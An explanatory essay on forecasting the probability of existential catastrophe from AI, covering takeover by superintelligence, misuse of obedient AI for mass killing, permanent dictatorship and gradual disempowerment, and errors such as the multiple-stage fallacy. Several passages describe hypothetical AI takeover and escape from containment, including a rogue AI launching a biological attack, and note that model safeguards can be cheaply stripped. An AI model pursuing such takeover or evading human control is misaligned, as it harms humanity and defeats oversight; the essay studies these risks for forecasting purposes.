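A forecaster might give AI takeover a 20% chance, extinction an 8% chance and existential catastrophe an 18% chance. If both extinction and existential catastrophe can happen only through takeover, the chance of extinction given takeover is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, and the chance of existential catastrophe given takeover is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. The chance of a takeover that people survive is 12% (20 − 8), and the chance of an existential catastrophe that people survive is 10% (18 − 8). The forecaster therefore thinks that a takeover people survive has a 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, chance of ruining their future.

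The forecaster might have reached these numbers by imagining 1,000 equally likely futures. AI takes over in 200 of them, with the following results:

| What happens after the takeover | Futures |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI creates nothing of value | 60 |
| Everyone dies, and AI successors flourish | 20 |
| People survive, but in permanent misery or confinement | 60 |
| People live comfortably for ever, but the AI wastes the rest of the universe | 40 |
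| The AI stays in control and creates a very good future for people and other minds | 10 |
| The AI hands control back | 10 |

The first two rows add up to 80 extinctions, or 8%. The first four add up to 180 existential catastrophes, or 18%. Other people could accept every number in that table and still give a different probability of existential catastrophe, because they have different values:

| View | Existential catastrophes | Probability | Given takeover |
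|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and wasted potential both count | 180 | 18% | 90% |
| Comfortable survival is good enough | 140 | 14% | 70% |
| Flourishing AI successors are as good as human ones | 160 | 16% | 80% |
| Humans must govern themselves | 190 | 19% | 95% |

Someone who holds the third view doesn't count every extinction as an existential catastrophe, so the equation at the start of this section needs adjusting for them. If they expected AI successors to flourish after nearly every extinction, they could consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which would be a mistake under Ord's definition.

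The chance that dangerous superintelligence leads to a given outcome depends heavily on which outcome is being forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives dangerous superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving and thinks only such a system could take over. If it arrives, the chance of takeover is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. The chance of existential catastrophe is 18 ÷ 40, or 45%, but the chance of extinction is only 8 ÷ 40, or 20%.

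## Adding routes that need no dangerous superintelligence

The forecaster in the last example gave dangerous superintelligence a 40% chance and existential catastrophe an 18% chance, and assumed that catastrophe could happen only through dangerous superintelligence. That assumption makes the second product in the identity zero. If the chance of existential catastrophe without dangerous superintelligence is instead 5%, the second product is 0.6 × 0.05, or three percentage points, and the total rises to 21%.

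In some of those futures, AI never becomes superintelligent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could still lead to human extinction, perhaps without reaching human-level intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system with narrow abilities could do great harm if essential services depended on it, or if many copies made the same mistake. But they say this doesn't show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe. In other futures, people build a superintelligence that does what they tell it to.

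### People using obedient AI for mass killing

For Nielsen's doomsday cult to destroy humanity with an obedient superintelligence's help, four things must be true. It must be possible for a small group to make a weapon that could kill nearly everyone. Somebody must want to use it, AI must help them, and everyone else must fail both to stop the attack and to recover from it.

Nielsen calls such a weapon a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether one is possible. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up once they understood the danger. That is some evidence that people can recognise a threat in time, although a cult seeking mass death would have seen the same danger as a reason to continue.

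Some people do want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. Police raiding the cult found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. He doesn't expect safeguards inside the models to hold, because armies and open-source developers will want less restricted versions. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that undoing much of this protection in an open model cost only a few hundred dollars.

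Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and watch dangerous groups, and they would have superintelligence to help them. People have coped with thousands of risky inventions by solving problems as they appeared. Nielsen replies that this works only if AI's abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that a new weapon can surprise experts. Fewer than ten countries have since acquired the bomb, which is more encouraging, but Nielsen thinks scarce nuclear material may explain why amateurs haven't built one, and a virus might not require anything so scarce.

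Even a successful attack might not be existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the misuse of AI for weapons only as far as mass injury and death. The isolated communities that made extinction so difficult in RAND's study would be more likely to survive a pandemic than a hostile AI, which could search for them. A forecaster should therefore give an existential catastrophe from an AI-assisted pandemic a far lower probability than the pandemic itself.

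Nielsen's argument also reduces the expected benefit of alignment research. Of the forecaster's 1,000 equally likely futures, 400 contain dangerous superintelligence, and each of those has a 45% chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose better research turns 100 of them into futures with an obedient superintelligence, where people have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe themselves. The research prevents 45 catastrophes, but people cause ten, so the total falls by 35. Nielsen is more pessimistic than this calculation, because he thinks alignment research makes AI more useful and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

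### A small group seizing lasting control

Obedient AI could also let a few people rule everyone else. Even totalitarian rulers have needed police, soldiers and officials, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this limits a government. If a government harms its security forces or the people they come from too badly, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. AI that took over surveillance and fighting would weaken both limits. It might also predict unrest and stop it early, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

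The group's control becomes an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and ruins humanity's future. The group would need AI that obeyed it over the law, a way to defeat or absorb its rivals abroad, and a regime that never fell.

One objection to this route is that tyrannies end, because rulers die, their heirs quarrel, economies fail and foreign armies invade. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that ran on AI might not collapse this way. This is a good reason to doubt that hunger or revolt would bring it down, but a weaker reason to dismiss quarrels over succession or foreign rivals with powerful AI of their own. A forecaster who considers this route likely should be able to explain how one group would come to rule the whole world and then pass on its power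 without splitting.

The chances of a seizure of power and of mass killing are partly linked, because both depend on how many people have access to very powerful AI. Wide access lets more people look for a recipe for ruin, while narrow access makes it easier for the few who have it to take control. Someone who expects governments to restrict access tightly should lower their estimate for terrorism and consider raising the one for dictatorship.

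Some forecasts may leave this route out because of how they define the outcome. A permanent world dictatorship would be an inescapable dystopia in Ord's sense. But the AI Impacts survey asked about disempowerment of "the human species", and a dictatorship would give a few humans more power than anyone has ever had, so respondents could reasonably disagree about whether to include it.

### Many smaller harms that end in collapse

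A catastrophe might also have no single cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

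A rough calculation shows why society's weakness could matter more than the shock. Suppose a blackout on that scale has a 5% chance each year. If society has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from one, the risk of an unrecoverable blackout over 50 years is about 0.25%. If years of accumulated damage raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, that risk is about 12%, even though blackouts are no more common.

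Historians can object that people have always rebuilt after past civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as happened with Covid-19. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid. Without a reason why the survivors could never rebuild, there are no good grounds for choosing 5% over 0.1% in the calculation above, and nearly all of the risk depends on that choice.

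In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes only the feedback that makes things worse, whereas people who see their society deteriorating organise, protest and change its direction. Kasirzadeh's account includes some resistance, but it doesn't help. For example, when citizens oppose surveillance, governments respond with more of it. She also allows for local recoveries within an overall decline.

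Jedlička's objection is a reason to lower the probability of gradual collapse, but he doesn't expect resistance to make everyone safe. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval, much as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

Kasirzadeh also notes that Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad. A forecaster who took that wording literally might leave out slow routes, even if they ended in the same permanent loss.

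### People gradually losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control without any collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies make what consumers want because consumers have money, most of which they earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Governments rely on their citizens' taxes, so they have a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

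If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would disappear, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Companies would hand over decisions because competitors that were slower to do so would go out of business, and governments would do the same to keep up with other countries. People might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI to write and explain laws.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. Someone who thinks comfortable survival is good enough would count only absolute disempowerment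 as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because many remedies would only move it elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If it regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they saw and thought. AI companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

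Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Whether that opposition would succeed depends largely on when it comes. People have the most power at the start, while they still do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. They have a good chance of keeping control if they become alarmed early, but if living standards rise for decades first, they may have little left to bargain with by the time they object.

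### Checking the list for gaps

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a way to check whether a list of routes is complete. It covers only *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, and classifies each case by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

| Who intended to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example | Matching route |
|---|---|---|
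| Nobody | Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and people starve | Gradual loss of influence |
| States | Automated drone forces escalate border conflicts into a world war | None |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen | Mass killing with obedient AI |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Mass killing with obedient AI |
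| AI | AI systems win a war, then harvest the biosphere, including people | AI takeover |

The table shows that war between states is a missing route. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, leaders try to look tough by programming their drones to respond to any violation of a border. Each automatic response triggers a larger one, and the machines keep fighting as the people die. The states don't set out to kill everyone, but Critch and Tsimerman count a mass killing as intentional if it grows out of an intention to kill anybody.

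Their last category also covers more than dangerous superintelligence. In the example, a narrow system that produces social media content starts the takeover by having an employee steal a more capable system. Carlsmith's APS systems might also take over without being superintelligent. Such a takeover belongs in the second product, because dangerous superintelligence would not have arrived. Carlsmith's 5% therefore includes risk from both products, and a forecaster who treats it all as risk from superintelligence would count takeovers by weaker systems twice by adding them separately.

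Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible omnicide, but not every existential catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately exclude extinction through falling birth rates. The categories also leave out permanent dictatorship, comfortable disempowerment and any collapse that large numbers of people survive.

### Counting each future once

Adding up the routes will overstate the total if some futures involve more than one of them. Suppose that, among the forecaster's 600 futures without dangerous superintelligence, mass killing plays a part in 14 existential catastrophes and accumulated damage plays a part in ten. Four futures appear in both counts, because years of distrust had left governments too weak to contain an engineered virus. The number of catastrophes is therefore 14 + 10 − 4, or 20, not 24. In general, for routes A and B:

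**P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)**

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the correct overlap only if the routes are independent. In this example, it would give 600 × (14 ÷ 600) × (10 ÷ 600), or about 0.2 futures instead of four. Real routes are likely to share causes. For instance, Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition can weaken safeguards against several dangers at once.

Critch and Tsimerman avoid the subtraction by putting each scenario in the first category on their list that fits it. In the example, this gives 14 catastrophes from mass killing and six from accumulated damage if mass killing is listed first, but ten of each if accumulated damage is listed first. The total is 20 either way, but the share attributed to mass killing drops from 70% to 50%. The rule is therefore safer for calculating totals than for deciding which danger matters most.

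The two products in the identity can also double count the same futures. Someone's estimate of the chance that terrorists use AI to destroy humanity this century may include futures in which a dangerous superintelligence also arrives. The step already covers those futures, so the forecaster should add only the probability of the others. Broad definitions can cause double counting too, as with Growiec and Prettner's "takeover", which already includes much of gradual disempowerment.

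### Catastrophes that nobody would call a disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes in another way, by whether they involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe. With C for such a catastrophe, brought about with the help of AI:

**P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)**

The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a great disaster, such as a gradual loss of influence or a bloodless seizure of power. They say a forecaster can't drop it without explicitly assuming it is zero. Estimates that start from a death toll, like those in the 2022 tournament, leave this term out.

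Combining this division with whether dangerous superintelligence is present gives four groups. The table uses the forecaster's 210 existential catastrophes in 1,000 futures, but the split between the columns is invented.

| | With a civilisation-scale catastrophe | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous superintelligence | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| No dangerous superintelligence | 20 | 10 | 30 |
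| Total | 130 | 80 | 210 |

A forecaster who considered only dangerous superintelligence would report 18%, and one who considered only great disasters would report 13%. A forecaster who considered only a superintelligence causing a great disaster would report 11%, about half of the true total of 21%.

The chance that a catastrophe is existential can also rise while the world becomes safer. Suppose 260 of the 1,000 futures contain a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and half of those catastrophes are existential. Better emergency planning then prevents 100 of the recoverable ones and ten of the existential ones. Of the 150 catastrophes that remain, 120, or 80%, are existential, yet the total risk has fallen from 21% to 20%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the joint probabilities as well as the conditional one.

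### Net risk

AI could also prevent existential catastrophes, perhaps by helping people to develop vaccines or to negotiate an end to a nuclear crisis. That benefit doesn't change the probability that AI itself causes one, so it belongs in a separate figure:

**Net risk = P(any existential catastrophe with AI) − P(any existential catastrophe without AI)**

Suppose that dangers unrelated to AI would have an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if nobody developed AI any further, and that AI would reduce this to 5%. If AI itself causes a catastrophe in another 21% of futures, the overall risk is 26% and the net risk is 18 percentage points. An optimist might accept the same benefit but put the risk from AI at 2%. Their overall risk would then be 7%, one percentage point lower than without further AI development. They could support developing AI for that reason and still consistently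 say that it has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

The benefit may be small or may not exist. Sienicki and Sienicki say that AI that speeds up its own development could improve defences but also make control harder, and that the net effect is unknown.

The forecast's end date also matters. Nielsen accepts that his real concern is scientific ingenuity put to destructive use, and that AI would speed up discoveries that might otherwise take centuries or never happen. If AI led people to a recipe for ruin in 2050 that they would otherwise have found and used in 2250, AI would add to the net risk in a forecast that ends in 2100 but not in one with no end date, because humanity would have been destroyed either way.

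## Combining the stages and finding the errors

Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes makes the total too high. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of stages often get a total that is too low, because they tend to treat stages that share a cause as independent.

### Stages that share a cause

Suppose catastrophe requires four stages, and their chances depend on how careful people are. If the world is careless, which has a 30% chance, each stage has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have; if it is careful, which has a 70% chance, each stage has a 20% chance. Averaged over both kinds of world, a stage has a 41% chance (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2).

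A forecaster who used 41% for all four stages would get 0.41⁴, or 2.8%. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.2⁴, or 19.8%, which is seven times higher. Following 10,000 futures through the stages shows what went wrong:

| | Careless futures left | Careful futures left | Total | Chance of this stage, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | – |
| After stage 1 | 2,700 | 1,400 | 4,100 | 41% |
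| After stage 2 | 2,430 | 280 | 2,710 | 66% |
| After stage 3 | 2,187 | 56 | 2,243 | 83% |
| After stage 4 | 1,968 | 11 | 1,979 | 88% |

Most possible futures are careful, but almost none of the careful ones get through the first three stages. A world that has got through all three is therefore almost certainly careless, which makes the fourth stage very likely. The forecaster who gives the fourth stage 41% is still using the original mix of careful and careless worlds.

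Few people could guess that the fourth number should be 88%. It is easier to work through the careless and careful worlds separately and combine the results at the end.

The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers show a similar pattern. Five of them gave at least a 65% chance that alignment would be much harder than building something dangerous, and on average they gave disempowerment 76%, compared with 36% for the other five and Carlsmith. This pattern affects the result when we combine their answers. Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave probabilities for all six premises. If we assume APS systems are feasible, multiply each person's other five answers and then average the products, the result is 15%, compared with 9% if we average the answers to each premise before multiplying.

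Ten people is a small sample, and a link between their answers at different stages doesn't prove a link between the events, because a pessimist might give high probabilities at every stage. But averaging each stage separately loses the link between answers, whatever its cause.

A failure at one stage can also make the next stage less likely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He can easily picture this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely. But he has also been thinking of revising his probability for the fifth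 premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely tied to worlds with full disempowerment than that probability reflects. Anyone estimating this step has to decide which effect is larger.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is Yudkowsky's name for the error of multiplying the probabilities of a long list of stages into a misleadingly small number. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall.

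By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and he went on to win the nomination. The entry accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, since unlikely things do happen. The more probable mistake was to assume that Trump would still have only even odds at each remaining stage after passing the first four. Whatever had helped him through the early stages, such as being a better campaigner than the experts thought, would help him in the later ones too.

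Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). It has three parts:

1. People don't estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had happened. Even those who try seldom change their minds as much as they would if they actually saw the events.
2. They overlook other ways to reach the outcome, so they treat stages as necessary when they aren't.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

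Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. One of his examples, which he calls "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", is a forecast by Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman disagrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion and says that he did condition each stage on the earlier ones. For instance, he thought the cost of running a revived mind on a computer was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agrees that the earlier stages are hard to imagine fully, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

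He also points out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many people will complete a multi-step process, and that it works much better than guessing the final number. Their success is weak evidence that the method works for AI, because a business can often count how many people complete each step, and we have no such counts for takeover attempts by misaligned superintelligences. Kaufman's other argument applies better here. Someone who guesses a single number for a large, uncertain event has little to go on, and listing the steps at least makes them think about how it would happen.

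Soares applies Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% at every stage, the overall probability for *n* stages will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. This gives about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects how many stages Carlsmith chose. Soares's own quick answers gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he takes the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the problem either.

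Carlsmith's own total is about 5% in both versions, which counts against the idea that the number of stages determined it. But he already knew his first answer when he wrote the shorter version, so the second estimate wasn't an independent test. A better test would give two groups of forecasters the same scenario, divided into three stages for one group and six for the other.

### Which side needs more to go right?

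Soares also complains that Carlsmith's framing hides how many things must go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so with this framing, moderate answers imply a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

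*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which Soares posted as So8res, gives a much longer list of requirements. There must be some way to use AI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak its technology to less careful rivals. Soares estimates a more than 90% chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people alive in 2022.

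But multiplying requirements for survival can go wrong in the same way as multiplying stages of catastrophe. Suppose the 30% of worlds that were careless in the earlier example are competent instead, and survival requires four successes. Each has a 90% chance in a competent world and a 20% chance in an incompetent one. Multiplying the 41% average across all four gives humanity a 2.8% chance of surviving, while the correct figure is again 19.8%.

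Soares anticipates this objection and accepts that the successes are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate chances, and listing more problems can't reduce it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's early response to Covid-19. His pessimism depends much more on this judgement about competence than on the length of his list. Someone who gives humanity a 40% chance of becoming much more competent about AI than it has been about pandemics can accept the whole list and still reject his 90%.

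Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes the related complaint that asking how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe leads readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and to forget how many companies and governments will eventually be able to build them. He thinks forecasters should instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", which is what players of strategy board games call a position from which they would be confident of winning. Here, it means a position where nobody is going to deploy AI that disempowers everyone. In principle, both questions should have the same answer.

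The total risk can depend heavily on the number of developers. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A reader who pictures a single typical developer will think of 10%. But developers may share methods and learn from one another's accidents, so treating them as independent could make the total too high.

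Carlsmith replied that forecasting the chance of a nearly ideal future would cover too much, including misuse of obedient AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. That seems right, because a forecast that ends in 2070 can look reassuring only because it leaves out the danger that remains after that year.

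Carlsmith replied to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate things they really require. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unrelated events, and it would be a mistake not to multiply their probabilities. Other arguments only appear to have many parts. A forecaster can't tell which kind of argument they have by counting stages, so they must look for what connects the parts. If one underlying factor connects them, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, Carlsmith thinks it should become a premise itself. The forecaster then also needs a branch for the cases where the factor is absent but the outcome happens anyway.

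Carlsmith doesn't think his premises leave out many routes to a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. Almost any such catastrophe would involve enormous damage, followed by disempowerment that ruins the future, so his last three premises are hard to avoid. The main gaps he sees are systems built without a strong incentive, systems deployed by accident, and cases where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. Lifland's estimates suggest the gap is moderate. He gave 30% for Carlsmith's six premises and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, including routes Carlsmith didn't mean to cover.

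Yudkowsky and Soares identify a real bias but overstate the case against dividing a forecast into stages. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier stages. A forecaster who rejects the method is left with a single overall guess, which may not account for the dependence between stages any better.

### Stories with hidden conditions

A forecaster can also make a catastrophe look too likely by telling a detailed story and never estimating its parts. Soares describes an AI that designs microscopic machines, which spread silently into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. The story is easy to picture, but it requires five things. The machines must be possible, the AI must be able to design them with very little testing, it must get people or laboratories to make the first ones, nobody must notice them spreading, and they must reach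 everyone. If each condition has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about a 33% chance of working.

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. It may explain why the AI Impacts question about losing control got the higher median.

Soares could reply that he needs only one of many possible stories to come true, and that an AI could choose a method nobody has thought of. That is a fair reply if he is defending the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win, but that claim then needs its own probability. A commenter on *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* complains that Soares takes it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. The objection matters here because that premise is most of the step from dangerous AI to catastrophe.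 Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied with reasons to believe it, such as how poorly human brains handle mathematics and how quickly AI overtook people at Go. He may be right, but the premise still needs an explicit probability that readers can dispute.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that slightly overestimating each item in a long list of alternative stories makes the total much too high, just as slightly underestimating each part of a long chain makes the total much too low. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 2%. The total is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. A forecaster who rounds each route up to 5% because smaller numbers feel overconfident will get 40%.

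An early version of Kaufman's cryonics forecast included so many categories of "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had to correct it. He suggests checking the probabilities of the parts against the probability of the whole. If someone gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China, their answers are consistent only if any war would be against both.

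### Bates's "Dissolving AI Risk"

Forecasters are also uncertain about the probability of each stage. Alex Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this uncertainty makes low-risk worlds much more common than people expect. His headline estimate is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if somebody invents artificial general intelligence.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, close to the 23.2% average when respondents estimated the total risk directly. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer separately for each stage and multiplied the answers. About half produced a risk below 3%, and about 5% produced a risk of 50% or more.

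The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. With six stages, there are six chances to draw a very low answer, and one is enough to make the result small. When Bates replaced the survey answers with numbers that were all within 1% of Carlsmith's, the lopsidedness disappeared, so it comes from the disagreement among respondents.

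The 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of the simulated risks. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 0.1% and 40%, it is √(0.001 × 0.4), or 2%, while the ordinary average is about 20%. Very low values influence the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average, and a single value of zero would make it zero. The geometric mean describes a typical simulation better, because a few simulations with very high risks pull the ordinary average up.

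The ordinary average barely changes. If the draws for each stage are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simulations should average about 18.7%. Bates mentions a simple average of perhaps 15%. The method therefore shows that much of an 18.7% chance of catastrophe could come from a minority of very dangerous worlds, not that the overall chance is 1.6%.

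A person deciding what to do usually needs the simple average. Suppose you are offered a seat on one of two planes, chosen at random. One has a 0.1% chance of crashing and the other has a 40% chance. Your chance of being in a crash is about 20%. If you used the geometric mean, you would think it was 2% and might decide to fly. Bates acknowledges that the simple average is higher than 1.6% and that people could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting probability.

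The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. Bates explains the idea with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flipped a coin and made ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of no civilisations at all. The average is misleading here because it gives the expected number of civilisations, while the question is whether any exist. But the AI estimates are already probabilities, so averaging them does answer how likely a catastrophe is.

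Bates is more convincing in arguing that the spread affects what people should investigate. If the world is either very safe or very dangerous, a plan designed for moderate risk may suit neither case, and finding out which world we live in could be very useful. Bates thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain a misaligned AI. In this survey too, much of the disagreement was about what happens after dangerous AI arrives. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as experts to some degree, and their answers multiply to 29.6%. They differed from the others mainly on containment, giving an average 76% chance that misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% across all respondents.

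Half of all possible worlds may not really have a risk below 3%. A simulation might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment, although perhaps nobody holds both. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when stages are correlated. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers show the effect on the average, which was 15% when each person's answers were kept together and 9% when they weren't. Bates also assumes that there is only one AGI to worry about, but people might contain the first and fail to contain the next.

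### A full calculation

The calculation below uses invented numbers for three forecasters who all give dangerous superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving. They disagree about how likely it would be to take over if it arrives, and how likely a takeover would be to end in existential catastrophe.

| | Pessimist | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous superintelligence | 60% | 60% | 60% |
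| Takeover, given dangerous superintelligence | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe, given takeover | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Step through takeover | 85.5% | 24% | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe through takeover | 51.3% | 14.4% | 1.5% |
| Other, non-overlapping routes | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total existential risk from AI | 53.3% | 16.4% | 3.5% |

The fourth row is the second multiplied by the third, and the fifth is the fourth multiplied by 60%. The other routes are those from the previous section, such as misuse of obedient AI. For simplicity, all of them occur in the 40% of futures without dangerous superintelligence, where together they have a 5% chance of ruining humanity's future. They therefore add two percentage points (0.4 × 0.05) to each total.

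The two percentage points from misuse and dictatorship make up less than 4% of the pessimist's total but 57% of the optimist's, so the optimist should worry more about those routes than about AI takeover. Dividing the optimist's total by the chance of dangerous superintelligence would wrongly include those routes and give a 5.8% chance of catastrophe once such a system exists, more than twice the correct figure of 2.5%.

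Changing one of the middle forecaster's inputs at a time shows which matter most:

| Input changed | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous superintelligence (60%) | 30% | 10.7% | 90% | 22.1% |
| Takeover, given dangerous superintelligence (30%) | 5% | 4.4% | 90% | 45.2% |
| Existential catastrophe, given takeover (80%) | 50% | 11% | 95% | 19.1% |
| Catastrophe by other routes, given no dangerous superintelligence (5%) | 1% | 14.8% | 20% | 22.4% |

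The chance of takeover has by far the largest effect, partly because it has the widest range. The wide range has a basis, because Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed much more about the equivalent of takeover than about whether it would be existential. Tripling the chance that dangerous superintelligence arrives, from 30% to 90%, only about doubles the total risk. The risk through takeover triples, but the other routes add less because fewer futures are left for them.

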